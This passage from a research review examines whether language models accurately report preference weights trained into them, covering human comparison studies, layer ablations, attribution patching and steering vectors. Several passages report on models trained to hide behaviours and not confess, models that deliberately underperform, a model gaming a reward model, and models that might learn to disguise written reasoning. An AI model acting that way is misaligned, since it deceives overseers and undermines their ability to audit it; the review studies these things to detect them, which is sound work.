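Psychologists have given people a very similar task. In three studies by Morris and colleagues, about 240 participants each made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two studies used hypothetical homes to rent. The third used real movies, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, which gave them a reason to choose sincerely. Participants were asked to pay attention to how they made their choices, but were not warned that they would have to report it afterwards.

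The correlation between a participant's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80.

Observers who estimated other people's weights had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, which is 0.17 and 0.25 lower than for people estimating their own. Informed observers could therefore match a good part of people's accuracy about homes, but much less of their accuracy about movies.

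People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that might explain the differences, including reasoning ability and how insightful people considered themselves, but found none that reliably did.

Plunkett and colleagues write in their later summary that a correlation of about 0.75 is "around the upper bound of human accuracy" in such tasks. That is below the human averages of 0.80 and 0.86, which makes the comparison a little generous to the models. But those averages come from a separate correlation for each person, while the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are pooled. The closest human equivalents are the coefficients of 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 from the analysis of all participants together. On that measure, the two models after introspection training were about as accurate as the people in the best of the three studies. The Qwen3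 model's 0.83 is an average of separate correlations, so it should be compared with the human averages, and it falls between those for the two studies of homes.

Even with matching statistics, the comparison is rough. Only 40% of the participants chose by the full weighted sum. Others counted every attribute they cared about equally, noted only which option was better on each attribute, or decided by a single attribute, as about half of the participants did with homes. Someone who chooses by size alone can easily report that, but Macbeth's five random weights can't be simplified that way. The researchers also had to infer each person's method from their choices before estimating the weights. Their procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly for simulated choosers whose weights were known, but they had no such check for the participants.

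Morris and colleagues also asked people which method they had used. Between 35% and 47% described it entirely correctly, when about 17% would have done so by chance. The models only had to report weights, so their scores don't measure whether they could describe how they combine those weights into a choice.

People had some advantages over the models. They could remember some of their choices. They also answered separate questions about how much an attribute mattered and in which direction, while the models had to give both as one signed number.

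Above all, the participants were describing their own ordinary preferences, and most people want a larger home and less traffic outside. The human task is therefore closer to reporting native weights (as with Jean Valjean's cereal) than trained ones (as with Macbeth's condo). On native weights, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 and 0.40 before introspection training, below all three comparable human figures. After training they scored 0.71 and 0.70, close to the highest human figure.

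## Do accurate reports depend on the process that makes the choices?

Suppose a preference-trained model reports that Prometheus puts a weight of −80 on guest rating, and its choices confirm that he avoids well-rated hotels. The internal state that produces those choices may also produce the reported −80. Alternatively, training may have separately stored a tendency to pick badly rated hotels and a fact such as "Prometheus dislikes high ratings". The model could then recite the fact without drawing on the tendency.

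A report is grounded if the state or process it describes causes the report. A recited fact can be just as accurate as a grounded report, so we can't use a high faithfulness score to distinguish them. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o's reports are grounded or recited.

### Two routes from training to a report

In a grounded report, preference training changes the learned weights, which then cause both the choices and the report. If the report is a recited fact, training still affects the choices through the learned weights, but it affects the report without passing through them. This second pattern is called causal bypassing.

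Random target weights can't rule out causal bypassing. They show that preference training caused the reports to match the targets, but both diagrams start with preference training. Under either diagram, the report would have changed if the researchers had drawn +80 for guest rating instead of −80.

To tell a grounded report from a recited one, researchers would have to change the learned attribute weights after training without changing any stored fact about them. If they could make Prometheus indifferent to ratings, a grounded report would move to about zero, while a recited one would stay at −80. But nobody knows in advance which parameters hold the preference and which might hold the fact.

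Derek Shiller's *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests how training on just the letters A and B could store a fact. A language model has something like a description of Spider-Man, which it can use to predict both what he says about justice and how he answers a villain who proposes ruling the town together. If researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of Spider-Man professing criminal intentions, the description would probably change, and so would other text the model writes about him. Training on Prometheus's choices could likewise change a description of Prometheus that the model also uses for its reports.

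This case doesn't fully match either diagram. A single description causes both the choices and the report, so the report depends on a cause of the choices, which Atkinson and colleagues would count as evidence of grounding. But the model can produce the report without examining itself, which is why Shiller doubts that such results reveal introspection. Shiller adds that a description would have to be very detailed to include a character's exact trade-offs, and finds the 2025 study particularly interesting for that reason.

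The distinction matters most in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a new prompt mentions that Prometheus is travelling with a sick child, and the model starts picking well-rated hotels for him. A report that depended on the weights in use would change along with the choices, but a recited −80 would be wrong. Training can't supply a correct fact for every situation, and people will often want a model's own account when they have no record of its behaviour to check.

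### Where the model stores its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs of grounding inside Qwen3, starting with the two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model. Both checkpoints choose well, but only the later one reports accurately. The model's layers run in sequence, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have passed on, so mechanisms in earlier layers can't use a preference stored in a late layer.

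The researchers tried to locate the preferences using ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what stops working. They removed the adapters from increasingly large blocks of early layers, and separately of late layers, and measured how strongly the choices and reports still correlated with the target weights. The point at which a correlation had undergone half of its total change gives a rough location for the information behind it.

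In the 64-layer model, these halfway points came five to six layers earlier in the accurate checkpoint than in the inaccurate one. The researchers speculate that the original model already has mechanisms for putting internal information into words, and that the inaccurate checkpoint stores its preferences in layers too late for those mechanisms to use but early enough to affect the choice between A and B.

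Two checkpoints from one run are weak evidence, because they also differ in everything else that the extra training changed. The Gemma-4 experiments add a little support. The researchers compared separately trained adapters for the 31-billion-parameter model, and the accurate one they tested also held its preferences in earlier layers. The researchers do not explain why preferences move to earlier layers during training.

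A second experiment controlled which layers were trained. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and it did not report accurately when the researchers put adapters on all of them. They then trained new versions with adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers and left the rest frozen. Finally, they froze the early layers instead.

| Layers with adapters | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Much higher than with all 40 |
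| Last 5, 10, 15 or 20 | About zero |
| Last 25, 30 or 35 | Negative |

The reverse test rules out the explanation that smaller adapters produce better reports. Training the first 20 layers led to good reports, but training the last 20 did not. Versions with adapters on at least the first 10 layers also reached a decision performance of 0.75 or more, so the versions that reported accurately had learned most of the preferences they were meant to describe.

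This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints because the researchers controlled where the preferences could be stored. It indicates that early storage helps this model report accurately. It doesn't yet show that the reports and the choices use the same stored preference, since training could put both a tendency to choose a certain way and a separate fact about that tendency into the early layers.

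### Comparing the parts behind choices and reports

If a model's reports and choices depend on one stored preference, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both. Different parts should matter if the model recites a separate fact when it reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of small adapters, each trained on the choices of a single new character.

The two adapters in a pair had the same character, training data, settings and starting values. They differed only in the frozen model underneath, which was the early checkpoint for one and the late checkpoint for the other. The researchers required both adapters to perform strongly on decisions and to format their reports correctly at least 90% of the time. They also required faithfulness to be below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one.

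They then scored every part of each adapter with attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each part contributes to a model's output. It estimates all the effects together from the model's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each part's contribution grows. Measuring the effects directly would require switching parts on or off one at a time and rerunning the model, and an adapter attached to 448 matrices has far too many parts for that.

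The calculation starts with the small adapter switched off and gradually turns it up. Let $\beta$ be the setting, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). At each setting, the researchers measure the gap $\mathcal{L}(\beta)$ between the model's predictions and those it would make with the adapter fully on. The gap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it reaches zero when $\beta$ is 1. For a single position in the text, the score of part $s$ is

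$$a_s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_s^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(\beta_k)}{\partial\hat\delta_s},\qquad \beta_k=\frac{k-\tfrac12}{K}$$

Here $\delta_s^{(k)}$ is the correction the part would add at full strength, $\hat\delta_s$ is the scaled-down correction it actually adds, and $K$ is the number of settings, which was seven in the main analysis. A strongly negative score means that turning up the part does a lot to close the gap. The researchers add the scores over all positions in the text, then average the totals over 50 prompts for each task.

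For choices, they measure the gap just before the model answers A or B. For reports, they measure it just before the model writes each character of a number, including any minus sign. They also measure it just after the last digit, because the model could still turn 10 into 100 there.

Each adapter now has one list of scores for choices and another for reports. The researchers compare the lists by their cosine similarity:

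$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_s a_s b_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s a_s^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s b_s^2}}$$

where $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the part's scores on the two tasks. If three parts had scores of −4, −2 and 0 for choices and −2, −1 and 0 for reports, the similarity would be 1, because the same parts matter in the same proportions. If only the third part mattered for reports, the similarity would be 0.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). Both groups relied most on layer 38 for reports. For choices, the accurate reporters also relied most on layer 38, while the inaccurate ones relied most on layer 49. This fits the idea that the reporting mechanism stays in the same place, and that reports become accurate when the preferences behind the choices are stored early enough for that mechanism to use.

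The result held up in two checks. The first dropped all the selection rules and used 10 randomly chosen pairs, which gave a difference of 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.33). The second varied the number of settings, which mattered more. The difference was only about 0.1 with two or three settings, jumped to 0.31 with four, and then declined slowly to 0.26 with seven, so the estimate seems fairly stable from four settings onward.

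### Switching on only the most important matrices

Attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. For example, they could switch on only the matrices that mattered most for Prometheus's choices and see how much of his reports those matrices could produce.

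They measured the share of the adapter's effect that $k$ matrices recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full adapter}\,\|\,k\text{ matrices})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full adapter}\,\|\,\text{no adapter})}$$

The share is 1 if the partial adapter produces the same predictions as the full one, and 0 if its predictions are no closer to the full adapter's than those of the model with no adapter. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as accurate ones to recover a given share.

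Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in accurate reporters. The researchers consider this consistent with more sharing between the tasks, but it could also mean that these adapters' effects are generally easier to reproduce from a few matrices. Counting how many matrices each kind of adapter needs on the task that produced the ranking would be a useful control. If accurate reporters needed far fewer there too, sharing would explain less of their 8-to-12-fold advantage.

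### How far shared parts support grounding

These results make it less likely that the accurate Qwen3 models are purely reciting a fact stored separately from the information behind their choices. If choices and reports drew on entirely separate information, the matrices that mattered for one task should have mattered little for the other. The inaccurate reporters came closer to that pattern.

However, every accurate reporter in the 32 pairs used the late checkpoint, and every inaccurate one used the early checkpoint. The pairs cover many characters but only two underlying models. Anything else that changed between the checkpoints could have raised the similarity, and dropping the selection rules doesn't fix this problem.

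The researchers therefore ran another test using only the early checkpoint. Its reports were poor on average but much better for some of the 100 characters than for others. If shared parts make reports accurate, the characters with the most accurate reports should have the highest similarity. The correlation, which the researchers call a "sign of life", was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity accounted for about 4% of the variation in faithfulness.

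Some of that weakness may come from the measurements, because a faithfulness score based on five attributes is very noisy. The early checkpoint is also poorly suited to finding grounded reports, because common sense could explain all of its modest average accuracy. A character whose random weights happen to be ordinary would get an accurate report even if the reports and choices shared no process.

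Similarity is also an unreliable way to tell which of the two groups an individual adapter belongs to. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among inaccurate ones. If both sets were normally distributed, about one in six accurate reporters would score below the average inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator" that gives the right answer through an ungrounded process, which would be causal bypassing in a single adapter.

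A high similarity also leaves some doubt, because one matrix can carry two pieces of information and switching it on brings in both. For example, part of a matrix could push Prometheus away from high ratings while another part stores the number to report. The attribution scores separate a matrix's individual outputs, but the direct intervention works only on whole matrices.

Changing a preference and measuring the effect on both choices and reports would give more decisive evidence. Researchers could try to alter a few parts of the model so that Prometheus's weight on guest rating, as estimated from his choices, moved from −80 to −40. If the reported weight also moved to −40 and the other four didn't change, it would be hard to argue that the model was reciting a separate fact. The existing intervention shows how much of the adapter's overall effect a few matrices can reproduce, but it doesn't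 test whether choices and reports change together.

A report might also depend on the stored preference and still misdescribe the decision. For example, a later layer might make the model favour whichever hotel came first in the prompt when the two were closely matched. A report based on the stored preference would miss this, because the influence enters after the stage that choices and reports share. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that reports depend on the stored preference than that they depend on the whole process that produces a choice. They also concern low-rank adapters, and fully retrained models might store preferences differently.

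### One vector, two effects

Related evidence comes from steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the risk-seeking models that Betley and colleagues had introduced. They trained a low-rank adapter in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B on examples of risky or safe choices, then examined what the adapter added to the model's activity.

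The adapter added nearly the same pattern almost everywhere, even while the model processed an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, so it acted much like a steering vector. The researchers then trained a steering vector directly on the choices, without the adapter. With this vector, the model chose accordingly and described its own attitude to risk at least as accurately as after ordinary adapter training.

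A single vector has little room to store both a tendency and a separate fact about that tendency. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already has a general representation of a concept such as risk, and that many of its mechanisms use this representation. In their account, training finds a vector that pushes the model towards the concept, which affects both its choices and its self-descriptions. The ten words closest to one vector for safe behaviour included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

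In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns for particular concepts to the activity of Anthropic's Claude models, which could sometimes tell that something had been added. Lindsey reads the steering-vector result as a sign of introspection, suggesting that models know their own tendencies at least partly through a similar mechanism.

The result also has a simpler explanation, which Lindsey describes in another context. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" without first recognising anything about itself. In the same way, a vector for risk could make a model favour risky lotteries and simply make the word "risk" more probable when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety.

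Many of the questions in this line of research make that easy. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the experiment to models that write insecure code or try to make a user say a particular word. Their questions included "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which the model was told to answer in one word. With one directly trained vector, 87% of answers about insecure code counted as self-aware, compared with 85% with the adapter.

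The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and applying one in the other's domain produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own representation. This counts against a single direction for self-awareness, but not against a general mechanism for self-description, which would still need different inputs to report different tendencies.

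None of these experiments used attribute weights, and accurate reports of such weights are harder to explain by a push towards one word. To report Prometheus's preferences, a model has to put −80 next to guest rating and +60 next to distance, and then give a different set of numbers for Macbeth. One constant push is unlikely to produce all these numbers. But Wang and colleagues also trained vectors that they added only where a code name appeared in the text. After training on distances from "City 12345" to other cities, a model could often identify the real city. A character's name might trigger a set of preferences in a similar way.

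Models do not always accurately report preferences that depend on a cue, though. When Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, the models learned the behaviour almost perfectly but did worse than the original model when asked about it. Both the adapters and the steering vectors failed this test. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that self-awareness degrades when a behaviour is hidden behind a trigger.

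A state can influence a report without the report being a good measurement of it. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines models' numerical ratings of their own emotion-like states. Adding a vector for such a state changed the ratings in the expected direction, so the state did influence the report. But asking the question also changed the state, and the ratings mostly reflected the changed state. Attribute weights should be less vulnerable to this if they are stable across prompts, but a report prompt could still change how the model weighs the options.

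### A stricter demand

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must be internal, so it can't run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and report from that representation rather than translate the state directly into words. The attribute-weight experiments do well on accuracy, and their separate context windows keep the influence internal. The Qwen3 results partly support causal dependence.

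Singh and colleagues set a requirement close to Lindsey's last condition and call it second-order computation. A first-order state is one the model uses to do a task, such as a preference for quiet hotels. A second-order state represents something about the first-order one, such as "noise is weighing heavily in this choice". They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values directly.

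A report could be accurate and grounded without any such representation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's internal activity exceeds a certain size. If tampering always increased the activity, the rule would detect tampering reliably, and its output would depend causally on the model's internal state. But the rule would still be a simple detector that triggers a fixed sentence. Prometheus's dislike of high ratings could be connected to the number −80 just as directly.

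They therefore think that the 2025 design controls well for privileged access but doesn't settle whether the model performs second-order computation. The model might report accurately by retrieving a stored fact instead of monitoring its decision. They also note that the experiment measures stable preferences, not the computation behind any one choice. The later Qwen3 evidence bears on whether the reports rely on a separate fact, but it doesn't establish second-order computation, because choices and reports could share every part of an adapter without the model representing that it has a preference.

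Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They list findings that would strengthen the case for it. The representation should apply across the relevant range of situations, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt or controlling its behaviour. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from the cue that normally accompanies it and show that the report follows the state.

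One could check whether a model that reports an attribute weight of −80 for guest rating also uses that information elsewhere. For example, it might warn a traveller that its recommendation depends mainly on an unusual dislike of high ratings, or correct for the dislike when told to ignore it. Doing so would not prove that the report depends on the process that makes the choices, because the model might be able to do both using only a stored description of Prometheus.

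Some researchers think internal evidence can already support a stronger conclusion. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies Lindsey's four conditions to models whose internal activity the researchers altered without changing the prompt. The study finds that, before answering, models process information about the alteration and regulate whether to express it, and interprets this as a functional form of metacognition. This evidence concerns the detection of an alteration and doesn't establish whether a model represents the attribute weights behind its own choices.

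The stricter demand is central to a claim that a model is aware of its own decisions. It matters less to someone who only wants to know why a model recommended a hotel, who could rely on a direct connection between preference and report, provided that the connection held in new situations. The imagined tampering detector would fail in a new situation if something harmless also increased the model's activity. A report about Prometheus would fail in the same way if it followed a cue that usually, but not always, accompanied his preference.

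## How does this ground truth compare with other kinds?

Drawing attribute weights at random is one way to know the right answer before a model describes itself. Other researchers have used different kinds of ground truth.

| Ground truth | How researchers obtain it | What they score |
|---|---|---|
| Random attribute weights | Draw them, train them in, then estimate what the model learned | Five reported numbers per character |
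| Existing priorities | Fit a regression to the model's choices | The attribute the model names as most important |
| A chosen attitude to risk | Pick a value and train it in | New choices |
| An implanted behaviour | Describe it in words and train it in | A description in words |
| The effect of a cue | Remove the cue and run the model again | A prediction of how the answer changes |
| A simulated user's weights | Assign them and show the model the user's choices | Recommendations to the user |

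### Priorities the model already has

Freedman and Toni studied models with no trained-in preferences, and the attribute a model named as most important matched the one they found by regression 61% of the time. Their method has an advantage over random weights because it identifies a reason for each decision. For each pair of drugs, they multiply every coefficient by the difference between the two drugs on that attribute, and take the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice as the reason for it. The reason can therefore vary between pairs even though the coefficients stay the same.

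Some of the mismatches were close calls. When the researchers sorted the decisions by the gap between the two largest contributions, the model and the regression disagreed on 42% of decisions in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11% in the quarter with the largest. Close calls matter less in the random-weight studies, because a report that swaps weights of 50 and 48 still has a correlation near 1.

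In these tests the model gave its choice and its reason on the same line, so it could have picked a reason to fit the choice. Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh context, to score how decisive each attribute was. The top-scoring attribute matched the regression 61.3% of the time, about as often as the stated reasons did.

To check that models weren't naming attributes arbitrarily, the researchers replaced one drug attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases. But anyone could guess that a label's border doesn't affect a patient's health. Random weights allow a harder test, because a character can care most about the border.

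### Preferences chosen in advance

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained a chosen attitude to risk into Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. The model picks between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. The rule behind the training is

$$V=\mu-\beta\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

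where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and the other returns 12% with a standard deviation of 45%. An investor with a $\beta$ of 0.0001 values them at about 5.97 and 11.78 and takes the riskier one. With a $\beta$ of 0.0045 the values are about 4.83 and 2.24, so the investor takes the safer one.

The researchers trained one version of the model towards each of these two values of $\beta$, then estimated each version's $\beta$ from its choices between new portfolios. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The researchers write that both targets lie within the estimates' 95% intervals, but the standard errors they report (0.000003 and 0.000017) put both targets outside. The misses are still tiny in practice, because neither would change the comparison between two portfolios in the experiment by more than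 about 0.2 percentage points of return.

Preference training with random weights uses only the letters A and B as labels. Buchanan and Foster instead specify how strongly the model should favour A, as log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\kappa\,(V_A-V_B)$$

Training then reduces the squared gap between these log-odds and the model's own. The number $\kappa$ sets how decisive the model should be, and A/B labels lose this information about scale. With log-odds labels, researchers could give two characters the same ratios between their weights but different strengths of preference, then ask the model which character cares more.

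Chosen targets are less useful for testing self-reports. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster measured were averse to risk before any fine-tuning, with a $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011, and both targets also describe investors who dislike risk. Either trained version could therefore correctly report that it avoids risk by describing a typical investor. Two targets are also too few for a meaningful correlation. A researcher testing self-reports could draw a separate $\beta$ for each of many characters, including negative values, which describe people who seek risk.

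The study also found that many models strongly favoured one position even when the two portfolios were identical, a bias that could affect the random-weight experiments. On an index where 1 means equal treatment, Qwen3-14B scored 0.001 and GPT-4o 0.009. Buchanan and Foster cancel the bias by showing every pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two log-odds. Atkinson and colleagues used Qwen3 models and fitted their regression without a term for position, so showing pairs in both orders would be a simple improvement. Preference training may already reduce the bias, since fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 0.836 to about 0.99.

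### Behaviours described in words

Shenoy and colleagues train a single low-rank adapter that lets many fine-tuned copies of the same model describe their implanted behaviours in words. One of these behaviours, always buying the cheapest home, amounts to a weight of −100 on price and zero on every other attribute, and a sentence describes it completely. A sentence describes Macbeth's taste in condos less completely, because "prefers small condos" is true whether his weight on floor area is −10 or −100.

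Descriptions in words can cover behaviours that have no natural scale, including ones a model has learned to hide. The researchers tested their adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as covertly promoting a country's interests. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

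The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The 59% therefore measures how well an investigation works, not how accurate a model's own statements are. The chance of a lucky guess is also hard to estimate, whereas with 500 random weights, guessing gives a correlation within about 0.09 of zero. Shenoy and colleagues had to measure a false-positive rate instead. The adapter produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that deliberately underperform, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that don't. In a summary of the work, they acknowledge that the adapter often makes models without any implanted behaviour describe one from the training examples.

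The approach also requires training many models. The researchers built 682 fine-tuned models to supply known behaviours, whereas a single preference-trained model holds 100 sets of weights.

One of their test models had learned 52 behaviours that all served one goal, getting high scores from a reward model, a system that rates responses during training. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of the behaviours, up from 2 without it, but it never stated the goal. Random weights can't reveal this kind of failure, because there is no deeper reason behind the preferences for the model to report. Prometheus, for example, dislikes high ratings only because a program drew a negative number.

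### Explanations checked by editing the prompt

Another option is to ask the model whether its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, then remove that part and check. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, did this with multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". They ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint, recorded whether its answer changed, and trained it to predict the result while penalising it for drifting from its original answers.

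The answers drifted a little despite a penalty for drifting, so some of the training labels no longer described the model. In those cases, its explanations matched its current behaviour rather than the outdated labels 79% of the time for hints, 82% in a task about judging the conduct of Reddit posters, and 63% in one about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

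The same comparison would be informative for random weights. Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as the correct answers in introspection training, although the models had learned slightly different weights. If the models' reports after this training correlated more closely with the learned weights than with the targets, the models would be doing more than reproducing the kind of answer they saw in training. The public data should be enough to check this. Estimation error in the learned weights would make the test harder to pass, so a positive result would be convincing.

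Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment that rules out background knowledge much as random weights do. They wrote nonsense questions in the same multiple-choice format and trained a model to give particular answers, without training it to explain them. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of these questions and for 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model without the nonsense training predicted this model's behaviour at chance level.

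Editing the prompt gives direct evidence of what affected one answer, and it works for subjects such as flattery and refusals, where nobody has a list of attributes. But it gives little evidence of how much each factor mattered. Two travellers might both change hotels if the noise figures were removed, even if one cares about noise ten times as much as the other.

Researchers could get both kinds of information by asking a model at what value of an attribute its choice would switch. In the two-hotel example, Prometheus prefers Hotel B by 40.9 points, and each star Hotel A loses makes it 20 points more attractive to him. He would switch to A if A's rating fell from 4.0 to just below 1.95 stars. A model would need neither the range of ratings nor an artificial scale from −100 to 100 to produce that figure, and researchers could check it by changing the rating in the prompt.

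### Weights that belong to somebody else

Hidden weights also appear in research on how well models learn what a user wants. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a user with hidden weights on features such as airline and price asks for flights in ordinary language, and a system must infer the weights to book later flights. Linlu Qiu and colleagues built a related task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's weight on each is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

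An ideal assistant would keep a probability for every possible set of weights $\theta$ and update it after each choice $c_i$ from the options $O_i$:

$$P(\theta\mid D_i)\;\propto\;P(c_i\mid O_i,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D_{i-1})$$

where $D_i$ is everything observed up to round $i$. Before its last recommendation, the assistant has seen four choices. Four choices among three flights can turn out in only 81 ways, while there are up to 625 sets of weights, so even perfect reasoning leaves some uncertainty.

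In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) re-analysed two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2 9B. The first was trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the second on the flights users actually preferred. On new conversations, the first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

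This task can test how a model handles uncertain evidence about a person, which attribute weights trained into the model's parameters cannot. But it doesn't test self-knowledge, because the evidence about the user is in the conversation and anyone who reads it can make the same inference.

The re-analysis offers a technique that would be useful for studying self-reports. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over conversations in which the user clearly liked or disliked a feature, such as a high price, and then blended this average into the model's internal states during other conversations. In the version trained on the ideal assistant, the recommendations shifted to match the inserted preference with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The other version scored 0.52. The edit had to cover eight layers and more than thirty positions in the text, because changing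 a single position in one layer had no effect.

A similar edit could test whether Prometheus's choices and reported weights change together, but this is difficult in the current design because only one character shops for hotels. Researchers would first need to train many hotel shoppers with different weights, then average the internal states of those who like high ratings and those who dislike them.

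### Interactions, thresholds and more attributes

Atkinson and colleagues list the simplicity of the preferences as a limitation, since each is a weighted sum of only five attributes. An interaction between attributes would not fit this form. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of −40 on ceiling height, plus a term that adds 80 times the product of floor area and ceiling height, both scaled from 0 to 1. Ceiling height then has an effective weight of −40 in the smallest condo and +40 in the largest. A regression without the extra term would estimate its weight at about zero. If the model reported that Macbeth doesn't care about ceiling height, researchers would count the report as accurate, even though ceiling height affects many of his choices.

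To test whether a model can report an interaction, researchers could add one randomly drawn product term for each character. They would then ask the model for the weight on ceiling height twice, once for a condo of 600 square feet and once for one of 1,400. The correct answers for this Macbeth would be −32 and +32. Including every pair of attributes would add ten coefficients to the original five, and estimating them would take many more choices.

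A model trained on a threshold has to be asked a different question. A traveller might reject any hotel louder than 45 decibels and otherwise ignore noise. The regression would turn this into a moderate negative weight, which wrongly implies that the traveller prefers 30 decibels to 40. Researchers could instead choose the cut-off at random, train the model on hotels close to it, and ask the model to state it in decibels. If the cut-off were drawn uniformly from a 50-decibel range, the baseline would be to always answer with the midpoint, which would be wrong by 12.5 decibels on average.

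Preferences can also peak in the middle of a range. Researchers could draw an ideal value for each character and subtract points for the squared distance from it. This would let them use attributes such as a refrigerator's internal temperature. Buchanan and Foster's rule squares the standard deviation, and its success suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model curved preferences.

More attributes would make each character's score more reliable. Halving the standard deviation of a random guess's correlation would take 17 attributes.

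### Influences the prompt doesn't name

The report prompt names the five attributes that matter, so a model doesn't have to identify what influences its choices and can't mention anything else. This makes the task easier than what an ordinary model has to do when a user asks for its reasons.

One small change would be to show ten attributes and give five of them a weight of zero. A larger one would be to train in an influence that isn't an attribute at all, such as a bonus for whichever hotel comes first:

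$$U(A)-U(B)+b$$

If the program drew a different position bias $b$ for each character, researchers could estimate it from the choices as the regression's intercept. They could then ask the model what affects the character's decisions, and afterwards ask directly whether the order of the options does. A model that mentioned the order only when asked directly might have access to its influence without recognising it as a reason. Researchers could also test models that already have a position bias, without training them, although those models' answers might draw on text about such biases in other models.

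### A general preference or the reason for one choice

The random-weight studies measure whether a model can describe a stable preference. If the model's reports change from one pair of hotels to the next, averaging them treats the change as noise.

A question about general priorities and a question about one decision can have different correct answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a paper on how people rate AI responses, makes this distinction between surveys about attributes in general and ratings of a particular response. It cites psychological research suggesting that how abstractly people think about a choice affects which features influence them.

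For Prometheus, guest rating has the largest weight. But if both hotels had 4.0 stars, rating couldn't affect his choice. He would still prefer Hotel B by 22.9 points, and 12.6 of those would come from its greater distance from the centre. A model that described only his general preferences would name guest rating as the main reason, while a model that could report on this decision would name distance. Researchers could test which kind of report a model gives by using pairs in which the character's most important attribute is tied, and confirm the answer by also setting the two distances equal. Even a correct answer might come from applying a remembered set of weights to the numbers in the prompt, so researchers would also need evidence from inside the model.

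Plunkett and colleagues also suggest extending this work to models that reason in writing before they answer. Researchers could compare the considerations in that reasoning with the learned weights to measure how faithfully it reflects what drives the choice. Many researchers consider it unsafe to train models directly on their written reasoning, because this could teach them to disguise it. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training models to describe their decisions more accurately would make the written reasoning more faithful without that risk.

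### A reason to conceal

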